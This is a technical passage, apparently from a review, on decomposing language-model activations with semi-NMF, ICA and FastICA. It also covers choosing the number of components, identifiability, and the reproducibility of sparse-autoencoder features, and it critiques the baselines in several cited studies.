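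Weekdays are also a favourable case. Shafran and colleagues chose units of time because earlier research had found that GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in a circle, with each day next to the one that follows it. The model may represent other concepts in a less orderly way.

### Parents and children

Shafran and colleagues therefore ran a broader test. They took 50 everyday nouns from GPT-4o, and parts and members of each, such as the tyre of a car, from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash write five sentences for each part, 873 in all. They used a two-level factorisation, with 500 components at the first level and 200 at the second. A first-level component counted as the child of a second-level component if it made up at least 2.5 per cent of that parent, compared with the 0.2 per cent that an even division among 500 would give.

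The researchers then amplified each component separately on 20 prompts and recorded which tokens rose most. They pooled the top ten tokens from each child and defined coverage as the share of these that also appear in the parent's top 50. For the baseline, they paired each parent with as many random first-level components as it had children.

| Model | Parents tested | Coverage of own children | Coverage of random components |
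|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The children's own lists hardly overlapped, so the children had distinct effects. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchies are properties of the MLP's activation space rather than artefacts of the decomposition.

The baseline is too weak for that conclusion. The update for $Z$ makes every parent a weighted combination of first-level components, and the later adjustment probably does not change this much. Amplifying a parent therefore roughly amplifies its children, so we should expect some coverage whether or not the children belong together. Suppose one component raises ten tokens about tyres, another raises ten tokens about Thursdays, and neither affects anything else. If effects add up, the sum of the two components raises all 20 tokens, and its coverage is 1. A fairer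 baseline would be to add random components together to make artificial parents, then measure how well these cover their own components. The published figures do not show whether real parents would do better.

Shafran and colleagues try to rule out that a single child accounts for the coverage by calculating coverage for each child separately and averaging the results, which gives 0.47 for Llama and 0.38 for Gemma. This check is weaker than it seems, because the average must equal the coverage of the pooled list when the children's lists are equally long and do not overlap. For example, if a parent has two children and covers all ten tokens of one and none of the other's, both measures are 0.5. Reporting the lowest coverage among each parent's children would answer the question.

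### Structure in the model or in the sentences?

There is good reason to think the trees reflect the model. Semi-NMF uses only activations, without labels linking Saturday to Sunday or either day to the word "weekend", so the grouping has to come from similarities that the model itself computes. The intervention on weekday neurons also supports this.

The dataset and the analyst's settings influence the number of levels and where they divide. The prompt for the sentences about time specified "both broad and specific terms", every day and month by name, and more than ten examples of each term. The second dataset came from a database of parts and wholes. Text like this already contains a hierarchy before a model processes it. An analyst who chooses 400, 200, 100 and 50 components will get four levels whatever the data look like, because fewer components have to combine what more components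 kept apart. In ordinary text, where weekdays are rarely mentioned, the same settings might give one component for all seven days or none.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's. GPT-2 Large has neurons that respond more strongly to particular weekdays, and probably others that respond to weekdays in general. Semi-NMF can find them when the text contains enough examples. The evidence that MLP layers are generally organised in hierarchies is much weaker. Running the same procedure on ordinary text would help test that broader claim, as would running it on a network with random weights, where any tree that appeared could not come from training.

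Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they benchmarked the method only with $k$ below 500. They leave open whether it works with thousands of components and say that scaling it up would take further engineering. They suggest replacing the multiplicative updates with projected gradient descent, which performed about as well in early trials and would make it easier to add penalties to the objective. A layer with 14,336 neurons that processes every kind of text may well represent many thousands of concepts, so components from a few hundred sentences are best understood as describing the layer's response to those sentences.

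Another way to handle this variety is to use different components in different regions of the activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives each region its own centre and a few directions of variation. It fits them with a mixture of factor analysers, which models each region as a Gaussian with covariance $WW^{\top} + \Psi$, where the columns of $W$ are the region's directions and $\Psi$ is the covariance of independent noise. This might suit weekdays well, since a region's centre could represent what the seven days share and its directions could represent how they differ.

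## Fitting ICA to language-model activations

NMF and semi-NMF find components that reconstruct the activations with a small error. This error can't be used to choose components in ICA, because with as many components as dimensions, any invertible change of coordinates reconstructs the activations perfectly. ICA instead finds components whose scores across tokens are as far from Gaussian as possible, on the assumption that these are the interesting ones.

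### Centre, whiten, rotate

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and each token varies independently in how much it concerns sport ($s$) and music ($m$), both with mean zero and variance 1. Each unit of sport writes $(2, 1)$ to the stream and each unit of music writes $(1, 2)$, so the activation is

$$a = (2s + m,\ \ s + 2m).$$

The analyst sees only the activations and wants to recover $s$ and $m$. Centring subtracts each unit's average, which is already zero here. The variance is greatest along $(1, 1)$, where it is 9, and smallest along $(1, -1)$, where it is 1. PCA would return these two directions, and both mix sport with music. Whitening projects the activations onto them and divides each projection by its standard deviation, 3 or 1:

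$$x_1 = \frac{s+m}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s-m}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are $s$ and $m$ turned by 45 degrees. The last step is to find the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian, which should turn them back. For a full activation matrix, the steps are

$$X = K\,(A - \mu\mathbf{1}^{\top}), \qquad Y = QX,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $K$ the whitening matrix and $Q$ the rotation.

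Whitening gives every direction equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. ICA can therefore find a faint feature that PCA or semi-NMF would drop because it barely affects the reconstruction error. But whitening also amplifies directions that contain nothing of interest. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) points out that ICA always returns as many components as the analyst requests, and if the data have fewer sources than that, some components contain only noise.

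### Reading a score and writing it back

The matrix $W = QK$ turns a centred activation into scores, and its inverse $Z$ turns scores back into an activation. (If there are fewer components than dimensions, $Z$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$.) In the example,

$$W = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2&-1\\ -1&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\ 1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $W$ gives the sport score as $(2a_1 - a_2)/3$. It subtracts the second unit's activation, even though sport raises it, because this is the only way to cancel the contribution from music.

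Confusing the two maps causes errors. Adding the column $(2, 1)$ to an activation raises the sport score by 1 and does not change the music score. Adding the reading direction $(2, -1)$ instead raises the sport score by $5/3$ and lowers the music score by $4/3$. Liu and Han therefore use the rows of $W$ to find where a component is active and the columns of $Z$ to intervene on it.

### Why selective features stand out

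ICA can find the right angle because mixing independent quantities makes them more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem describes. Suppose $s$ is zero on 90 per cent of tokens and $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$, equally often, on the rest. Its variance is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, the average of its fourth power is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, and its excess kurtosis is $10 - 3 = 7$. For independent sources with variance 1 and weights $c_i$ whose squares add up to 1, the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ of the mixture is

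$$\kappa\Bigl(\sum_i c_i s_i\Bigr) = \sum_i c_i^4\,\kappa(s_i).$$

An equal mixture of two such sources weights each by $1/\sqrt2$, so its excess kurtosis is $2 \times \tfrac14 \times 7 = 3.5$. For $n$ sources it is $7/n$. If $m$ has the same distribution as $s$, the whitened coordinates above both have an excess kurtosis of 3.5, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises both to 7.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If it held 768 independent sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 7, an equal mixture of them would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.009. A random direction in the whitened space weights some sources more than others, so its excess kurtosis would average about 0.027, still very close to the Gaussian value of 0. A direction that isolates one source would have an excess kurtosis of 7 and stand out clearly.

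If a feature is nonzero on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with both signs equally common and a fixed magnitude, its excess kurtosis is $1/p - 3$, so rarer features stand out more. A feature that is nonzero on a third of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 0, so kurtosis cannot be used to distinguish it from a Gaussian mixture, even if a person would find the feature easy to interpret.

### The FastICA objective

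FastICA, an algorithm that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, usually replaces kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to outliers. With the log-cosh contrast, the objective is

$$\max_{QQ^{\top}=I}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\,\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} G(y_{jt}) - \mathbb{E}\,G(\nu)\right|, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u,$$

where $y_{jt}$ is the score of component $j$ at token $t$ and $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The average of $G$ is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.299 for the equal mixture of $s$ and $m$, and 0.247 for $s$ alone, so the pure source is again furthest from the Gaussian value. Liu and Han write the objective more briefly, as the maximum of the average of $G$. Taken literally, that would favour light tails, since heavy-tailed scores have the lower average, but FastICA's update works the same way whether $G$ has a plus or a minus sign.

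For large scores, $\log\cosh$ grows roughly in proportion to the score, while kurtosis uses the fourth power. Among a million tokens, one with a score of 30 adds 0.81 to the kurtosis but only 0.00003 to the average of $\log\cosh$.

The update changes each direction $q$, a row of $Q$, to

$$q \leftarrow \frac1n\sum_t x_t \tanh(q^{\top}x_t)\ -\ q\,\frac1n\sum_t\bigl[1-\tanh^2(q^{\top}x_t)\bigr],$$

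where $x_t$ is the whitened activation at token $t$. After each round, the parallel version of FastICA makes all the directions perpendicular again and gives them length one.

The version based on kurtosis is easier to follow by hand, because it multiplies the cube of each source's weight in $q$ by that source's excess kurtosis. If $q$ starts 30 degrees from sport, its weights on sport and music are 0.866 and 0.5. When both sources have the same kurtosis, cubing the weights and rescaling them reduces the angle to 10.9 degrees, and a second round reduces it to 0.4 degrees. But when the sources are near-Gaussian, their excess kurtosis is close to zero, so the update is tiny and chance variation in the sample can determine its direction. This is probably one reason some components converge slowly or not at all.

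### Does ICA find independence or sparsity?

Neuroscientists disagree about the role of heavy tails when ICA is applied to functional MRI (fMRI), which maps brain activity through changes in blood flow. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that two ICA algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, work well on fMRI data because they can handle sparse components, and that independence matters much less.

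In their simulations, each component is a picture of 100 by 100 points with higher values inside a rectangle than outside it. One rectangle covered 15 per cent of the picture and the other 20 per cent. The two components are independent when the second rectangle covers the same share of the first as of the whole picture, here 20 per cent. With one choice of values, both algorithms failed to separate the independent pair. They succeeded when the researchers moved one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped, although this made the components dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4 and 5 per cent of the picture, the algorithms worked regardless of the overlap.

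Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people while they watched flashing chequerboard wedges, and varied how much the wedges overlapped. They chose one overlap to make the two responses independent within the part of the brain that responded to the full disk, but it made little difference to the results. Including more of the surrounding brain in the analysis, which made the active regions a smaller share of the data, helped in most cases.

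Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, reply that the failures came from the shape of the distributions. A source includes both the rectangle and its background. With the medium and large rectangles, its values form two humps and its excess kurtosis is near zero, so algorithms designed for a single peak with heavy tails should fail. Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with these distributions, mixed them at random and tried several algorithms, including the more flexible ICA-EBM. An error of 0 means perfect separation, and they counted anything below 0.1 as good:

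| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA and Infomax did best with the very large rectangles, which are the least sparse by the original paper's definition. With the large rectangles, switching Infomax to a setting for light-tailed sources cut its error from 0.924 to 0.026.

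The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. The published formulas give the highest kurtosis when a rectangle covers about 95 per cent of the picture. The other 5 per cent is background, and those few points lie far from the average. ICA centres its data, so zero means the average, and the source is sparse by that measure. It would not be sparse if zero meant the background value. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on this choice.

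Calhoun and colleagues are right about ICA in general, because ICA-EBM separated independent sources that were not sparse in either sense. But all the sources in their rectangle experiments were independent, so the experiments do not contradict the finding that FastICA can also recover dependent ones. FastICA also separated dependent sources in another example from the original paper, where at each observation one source takes a large Gaussian value and the other a value about a tenth of the size. Calhoun and colleagues correct the claim that these sources are Gaussian, since their excess kurtosis is above 3, but the sources are still dependent because when one is large the other tends to be small.

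An analyst who applies FastICA to language-model activations should therefore read a component as a direction along which activations have unusually heavy tails. A component's score may still depend on the scores of other components.

### What happens to correlated features

Whitening followed by rotation always makes the scores uncorrelated on the data used for the fit, so ICA cannot recover two correlated features exactly.

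Suppose "animal" is present on 10 per cent of tokens and adds $z_A$ to the activation, and "dog" is present on half of those tokens and also adds $z_D$. The two features have a correlation of about 0.69. ICA could return "animal" and an uncorrelated score that is positive for dogs and negative for other animals, with excess kurtoses of about 5 and 7. It could also return "dog" and "animal other than a dog", which have a correlation of only $-0.05$ and excess kurtoses of about 15 each. Because the second pair has much higher kurtoses and is nearly uncorrelated, ICA should return something close to it.

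The component for dogs would then have the direction $z_A + z_D$, and the one for other animals would have the direction $z_A$. The second component's direction is correct for animals in general, but its score would be near its minimum on dogs. An analyst could easily label this component "animal" from its highest scores and conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals. As with the rectangles, FastICA can separate features that exclude each other, even though they are dependent, but it has to redefine features that usually occur together.

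Features like these are probably common in text, where topics have subtopics and styles have their own vocabulary. It would help to list the tokens where a component's score is unexpectedly low as well as those where it is high.

### From word embeddings to hidden states

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, before using it widely on language models' internal states. Musil and Mareček report that Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira showed in 2023 that ICA reveals semantic structure in embeddings of words and images, and that this structure is consistent across languages and between words and images. Musil and Mareček had tested the interpretability of components with a word-intruder task, where the aim is to spot a word that does not belong with a component's other words. They found that components of word embeddings almost always have a meaning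 on only one side, positive or negative.

In their 2024 paper, they moved on to the hidden states of Llama 3. They had the model generate about 94 million words of text and took 250,000 different words that occurred at least five times. For each word, they ran a prompt of the form "The meaning of the word …" and saved the last token's hidden state at layer 8. They used PCA to reduce these vectors from 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions to 512 or 1,024, then ran FastICA. They scaled each word's vector of scores to length one and counted a feature as present if the absolute value of its score exceeded a threshold.

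GPT-4o named the components from their words. In the larger Llama model, with 512 components, more than 20 were about particular languages, more than 15 about geographical objects and more than 40 about programming. Over 10 grouped words by their first or last letters. Words also belonged to sensible combinations of components. "Shostakovich" and "balalaika" belonged to the components for musical instruments and Russian, and "strumming" to those for musical instruments and verbs.

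The names are less reliable than the word lists. GPT-4o called one component "Nonsense", although the words it shared with musical instruments included "bassoon" and "veena". The paper also doesn't compare the combinations with those from PCA or random directions, so it is unclear how much they depend on ICA. A fixed prompt around an isolated word is a narrow test, because the hidden state has little context to represent.

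### Making FastICA settle on running text

Liu and Han (June 2026) fitted ICA to the activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base on ordinary text. For every layer of each model, they recorded one million residual-stream activations at random positions in Pile-10k, a collection of 10,000 documents. They cut documents off at 1,024 tokens and gave the model all the text before each sampled position as context. They also factorised each model's table of token embeddings, which has 50,257 rows in GPT-2 and about 250,000 in the other two models.

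If a million activations are taken from 10,000 documents, each document supplies 100 on average, so a component about an unusual topic could have hundreds of high scores that all come from a few documents.

Plain FastICA often failed to converge on these activations. One cause seems to be tokens with extremely long activation vectors, which distort the covariance used for whitening. ICA also fits components to single odd tokens, because it searches for strongly non-Gaussian directions, and a score that is zero on all but one of a million tokens has an excess kurtosis of about a million.

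The other cause is the stopping rule. After each round, FastICA compares every direction with its previous version and calculates 1 minus the absolute cosine between them. It stops only when the largest of these values is below $10^{-4}$, meaning no direction has turned by more than about 0.8 degrees. One slow component out of 768 is enough to stop the whole layer from converging. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists related problems with ICA on brain data, including local optima and heavy computation. Liu and Han speed up FastICA by running it on graphics processors, and they use three remedies to help it converge.

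Their first remedy is to scale each activation to length one before centring and whitening. If a layer still fails the strict rule, they accept it when 95 per cent of the components have settled. They keep the remaining components but mark them as unstable, up to 38 of them in a GPT-2 layer with all 768. If even this fails, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16. In GPT-2, scaling and the 95 per cent rule had the following effect on the number of accepted layers, out of 12:

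| Activations per layer | Raw, strict rule | Scaled, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Scaled, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, both remedies together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced the total number of iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. With 100,000 activations, however, scaling reduced the number of iterations but did not increase the number of accepted layers.

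The top row shows why acceptance is a poor measure of quality. After whitening, a typical token's vector in $d$ dimensions has length $\sqrt d$, so a direction that points straight at it gives it a score of $\sqrt d$, and that one token adds about $d^2/n$ to the direction's kurtosis. For GPT-2, this increase is about 590 with 1,000 activations and 0.6 with a million. A fit to 1,000 activations can therefore easily settle on directions that each single out one token, which would be useless on new text. For Gemma 2 2B, the increase is still about 5 with a million activations if the analyst keeps all 2,304 dimensions. The number of activations needed grows with the square of the model's width.

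Halving the number of components can also remove rare features, which ICA is good at finding. When FastICA fits fewer components than there are dimensions, the whitening step normally keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest, and a rare feature contributes little variance. Musil and Mareček's reduction from 8,192 dimensions to 512 carries the same risk. Liu and Han sensibly treat a reduced number of components as a sign that a layer is difficult to fit, but a feature missing from such a layer may have been lost during whitening.

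### How non-Gaussian are the components?

Liu and Han checked the fits by calculating the excess kurtosis of a million scaled activations from each layer, projected onto three sets of directions: 32,768 random directions, the directions that publicly available SAEs use to write their features, and the ICA reading directions. In all three models, projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and those onto ICA directions typically had the highest kurtosis.

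ICA's lead over the SAEs is expected, because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and SAE training does not. The lead confirms that the optimisation worked but does not show that ICA's components are easier to interpret. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses ICA's reading directions but the SAEs' writing directions. In the example with sport and music, projecting onto the reading direction $(2, -1)$ isolates sport and gives an excess kurtosis of 7. Projecting onto the writing direction $(2, 1)$ gives $5s + 4m$, with an excess kurtosis of only 3.7. Using the SAEs' reading directions, which their encoders contain, would make the comparison fairer.

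The gap between SAE directions and random ones is more informative, because SAE training produces heavy-tailed directions too, even though it does not aim for high kurtosis. This supports the idea that selective features have heavy-tailed activations, which ICA can search for directly. PCA directions or single dimensions of the residual stream would have been a stronger baseline than random directions, since they might also have heavy tails.

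Not every ICA component is heavy-tailed. Among 50 components from GPT-2 that Liu and Han sampled for labelling, the excess kurtosis ranged from $-1.1$ to 298. The component with the highest value was for the word "after". A feature present on one token in 300 would have roughly the same excess kurtosis. The annotators could not explain the component with the lowest value.

### What scaling to length one discards

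Scaling activations to the same length makes $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ identical. If the model uses the length of an activation to represent how strongly something applies, ICA can't detect that strength after scaling. Liu and Han note only that the components remain useful without this information.

Scaling also changes the meaning of a score. Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A token with one unit of the first feature and none of the second stays at $(1, 0)$. If the token also has ten units of the second feature, its activation is $(1, 10)$, which scaling turns into roughly $(0.1, 1)$. The first feature's value has fallen by 90 per cent, although its amount has not changed. After scaling, a score reflects a feature's share of the activation more than its amount, and features that were independent become dependent because they share a divisor.

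The loss may affect the network less than the analyst, because layer normalisation makes later layers respond mostly to the direction of the residual stream. But the stream's length still affects how easily those layers can change its direction. Adding $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ turns the vector by 45 degrees, while adding $(0, 1)$ to $(100, 0)$ turns it by about 0.6 degrees. A component found on scaled activations could therefore look equally strong on two tokens even though later layers can easily overwrite it on only one of them.

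The analyst can save the original length of each token's activation vector, which takes almost no storage, and check whether any component's scores correlate with it. Steering also requires these lengths. The columns of $Z$ describe changes to a scaled activation, so the analyst has to multiply a column by the token's original length before adding it to the residual stream. Otherwise, the same column would change a short vector much more, relative to its length, than a long one.

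## Choosing the number of components and checking that they recur

NMF, semi-NMF and ICA all require the analyst to choose the number of components, $k$, and they return $k$ components whether or not the layer contains that many distinct patterns. Many other sets of components may fit the same activations equally well. Refitting helps with both problems, because a good value of $k$ should give similar components each time.

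### What k controls

In NMF, $k$ determines how finely the method divides the activations. If $k$ equals the number of units, one exact solution has a single unit as each component and the activations themselves as the coefficients. The analyst would then be interpreting individual neurons, so useful values of $k$ are normally much smaller.

In semi-NMF, the lowest achievable error at each $k$ is almost determined before fitting. Gillis and Kumar prove that the best semi-NMF with $k$ components has an error no higher than the best unconstrained factorisation with $k-1$. One can construct such a semi-NMF by taking $k-1$ components from PCA without centring and adding a component equal to minus their sum. If a token has any negative coefficients, adding a large enough constant $c$ to all its old coefficients makes them nonnegative. Giving the new component a coefficient of $c$ cancels these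 additions, so the reconstruction is unchanged.

The error of the unconstrained factorisation is the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. If these squares are 100, 25, 4 and 1, the error is 5 with two components and 1 with three. A semi-NMF with three components must therefore have an error between 1 and 5. A plot of error against $k$ mostly shows how many directions the activations vary in, which PCA can show with less computation. Components beyond the number needed for an exact fit are useful only if the method also requires sparsity.

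ICA cannot return more components than the activations have dimensions, because it rotates whitened data and a rotation has only as many axes as the space. With fewer components, its reconstruction error is normally the same as that of centred PCA with the same number of components, because the rotation doesn't change the reconstruction. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to judge whether the rotation found any structure.

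### Choosing k

**Held-out error.** The error on the data used for the fit should fall as $k$ grows, so the analyst needs data that the fit did not use. The analyst can fit the components on some documents, find coefficients for the tokens of other documents and measure the error there, but this test does not penalise large $k$ enough. Each new token's coefficients depend on the same activations that they have to reconstruct. With two units, for example, the components $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reconstruct every nonnegative observation perfectly.

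A stricter test is to hide individual entries of $A$, fit the rest and predict the hidden values. Suppose the first unit is always twice as active as the second, and the analyst hides the second value of the observation $(4,2)$. With the single component $(2,1)$, the visible 4 gives a coefficient of 2, which correctly predicts a hidden value of 2. With the components $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the visible 4 determines only the first coefficient, and the hidden value depends only on the second, so it can't be predicted. The error on hidden entries can therefore rise when $k$ is too large.

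**Predictions after reconstruction.** For a language model, the analyst can replace a layer's activations with their reconstruction and measure the loss on the next token. A common score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when all the layer's activations are set to zero. If the three losses are 10, 3.35 and 3, the score is 0.95. That sounds excellent, but a rise in loss from 3 to 3.35 means that the model assigns the correct token about 30 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. The raw increase in loss is worth reporting too.

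When Shafran and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 400 in semi-NMF, concept detection generally improved, but it got worse at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that $k$ may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer. They also fitted only 200 sentences, which could explain the drop instead. The general improvement is hard to interpret too, because components tend to get narrower as $k$ grows, and sentences about a single word are probably easier to distinguish from neutral sentences than sentences about a broad theme are.

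The analyst can fit each value of $k$ several times and count how many components recur. The share that recur often favours small values of $k$, so it is not enough to choose $k$ on its own. For example, 90 per cent of 50 components is 45, while 50 per cent of 400 is 200. A reasonable choice is the largest $k$ at which the number of recurring components is still growing and the error on entries hidden from the fit has not begun to rise. If most components at that $k$ do not recur, the analyst can still keep the fit and interpret only those that do.

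### Different components, same reconstruction

Suppose a layer has two units and the activations are $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Three pairs of components reconstruct them exactly:

| Components | Coefficients for $(2,1)$ | Coefficients for $(1,1)$ | Coefficients for $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $2,\ 1$ | $1,\ 1$ | $1,\ 2$ |
| $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | $1,\ 0$ | $\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13$ | $0,\ 1$ |
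| $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ | $\tfrac78,\ \tfrac58$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12$ | $\tfrac58,\ \tfrac78$ |

The coefficients are never negative, so semi-NMF allows all three pairs. NMF rules out only the last pair, because its components contain negative numbers. The pairs would lead to quite different explanations. The first observation is a pure example of one component with $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, but a fairly even mixture of both components with $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. Neither the reconstruction error nor the model's loss can distinguish the pairs, because their reconstructions are identical.

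More data can rule out alternative components in NMF. As in the earlier example of eyes and mouths, adding the observations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ leaves only the first pair. Semi-NMF still allows the pair $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, which reconstructs $(1,0)$ with coefficients $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac18$.

In fact, plain semi-NMF with two or more components never has a unique solution. For any positive $\epsilon$,

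$$z_1y_1 + z_2y_2 = z_1(y_1 + \epsilon y_2) + (z_2 - \epsilon z_1)\,y_2,$$

where $z_i$ is a column of $Z$ and $y_i$ is the matching row of $Y$. The analyst can subtract some of one component from another and increase the first component's coefficients to compensate. All coefficients stay nonnegative and the error does not change. NMF permits this only while $z_2 - \epsilon z_1$ has no negative entries.

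The sparsity rule that Shafran and colleagues add to semi-NMF shortens the lists of neurons and also strongly influences which components the method finds. Suppose the Tuesday component already has the maximum number of neurons. Subtracting some of the Monday component would add neurons that only the Monday component uses, which the rule forbids. If the two components used exactly the same neurons, the subtraction would still be possible, so sparsity does not guarantee a unique solution. The results also depend on the chosen percentage, so an analyst should check whether the main components still appear when it changes from 1 per cent to, say, 2 per cent.

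### When there is only one answer

An exact NMF is unique, apart from order and scale, if each component has a unit that no other component uses and occurs alone in at least one observation. In the example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have their own units but do not occur alone in the original three observations. The components $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ do occur alone, but they share both units. Each pair meets only one condition, which is why both factorisations are possible.

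Researchers call conditions of this kind separability. In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden proved that NMF recovers the correct parts of pictures if each part, in each of its positions, has a pixel of its own and the collection contains every combination of positions. Later results have weaker conditions, but they generally still require enough well-placed zeros in both $Z$ and $Y$. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) cites several algorithms for separable or nearly separable data. Such algorithms choose the components from the observations, so in the example they would return $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$.

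Neural networks probably meet these conditions only in part. ReLU layers produce many zeros, but if most neurons are polysemantic, few components will have a neuron that no other component shares. The theorems also describe the best solution, but the usual algorithms can stop at a worse one.

Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that ICA can identify the sources, up to order, sign and scale, if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources and at most one source is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance remain independent when rotated, so ICA could not recover the original pair. A single Gaussian source can be recovered because the other sources fix its direction.

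Correlated features or superposition would break these assumptions. FastICA might still return the same components on every run, but the theorem would no longer imply that they are the features. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, two sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian are almost as hard to separate as two Gaussian ones.

### Refitting and matching

Since the theorems rarely settle the question for real activations, the analyst has to test whether components recur. The procedure is simple:

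1. Fit the factorisation several times on the same data with different random seeds.
2. Fit it again on separate sets of documents or pictures.
3. Scale every component to length one and calculate the cosine similarity between each component of one fit and each component of another.
4. Match the components one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Report the share of matched pairs above a threshold, along with the distribution of similarities.

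The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the best matching in step 4. For ICA, the analyst should use absolute similarities, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign matters in semi-NMF, where a component and its opposite are different.

A simpler approach than one-to-one matching is to pair each component with its nearest neighbour in the other fit, but several components can then share one neighbour. Suppose one fit has a component for each day of the week and another has a single component for all days. If each day's component is similar enough to the general one, all seven seem to recur, although only one can have a one-to-one match. The choice seems to matter little for SAEs, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched features. It could matter more for semi-NMF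 components that share many neurons.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is common for SAEs, but how strongly it indicates a match depends on the method. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so 0.7 is strong evidence of a match. But two long vectors whose entries are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so dense NMF components could pass the threshold by chance. Sparse semi-NMF components are much less likely to do so, because two random sets of 143 neurons out of 14,336 share only about 1.4 neurons on average. For NMF, the analyst can shuffle each unit's weights across the components of one fit, repeat the matching and count how many pairs still pass.

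The two-unit example shows how loose the threshold can be. The component $(2,1)$ has a cosine of 0.89 with $(1,0)$ and 0.71 with $(3,-1)$, so all three components would count as recurrences of one another. Comparing coefficients on the same new tokens helps tell them apart. In the original data, the first component's coefficients are 2, 1, 1 with one pair of components and 1, $\tfrac13$, 0 with another, so the coefficient for the observation $(1,2)$ changes from 1 to 0.

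Rerunning the algorithm with new seeds tests whether the components depend on where it started, and rerunning it on new data tests whether they depend on the particular sample. If the seed is fixed, as in Ecco's NMF tool, repeated runs on the same data return identical components, so their recurrence is not evidence that they are stable. Liu and Han mark an ICA component as unstable when it was still changing at the end of a single run, which is different from failing to recur across seeds or samples.

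Brain researchers have used a version of this procedure for ICA since Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced the software package Icasso in 2003. Icasso runs FastICA many times from different starting points, on resampled data, or both, then groups all the components by their absolute correlation. A reliable component appears as a tight cluster with about one member from each run. A cluster's quality score is the average similarity within it minus the average similarity to components outside it, so a cluster with values of 0.95 and 0.10 scores 0.85. The user can keep the most central member of each good cluster and discard the loose clusters.

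Icasso's approach is easy to apply to language models because it needs only repeated fits. Resampling whole documents rather than individual tokens avoids making the test too easy. If tokens were resampled individually, every sample would usually contain tokens from the same documents.

### How sparse autoencoders do on the same test

Researchers have studied reproducibility more thoroughly for SAEs than for factorisations of language-model activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features and used TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

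Paulo and Belrose matched the features' reading directions (in the encoder) and writing directions (in the decoder) separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

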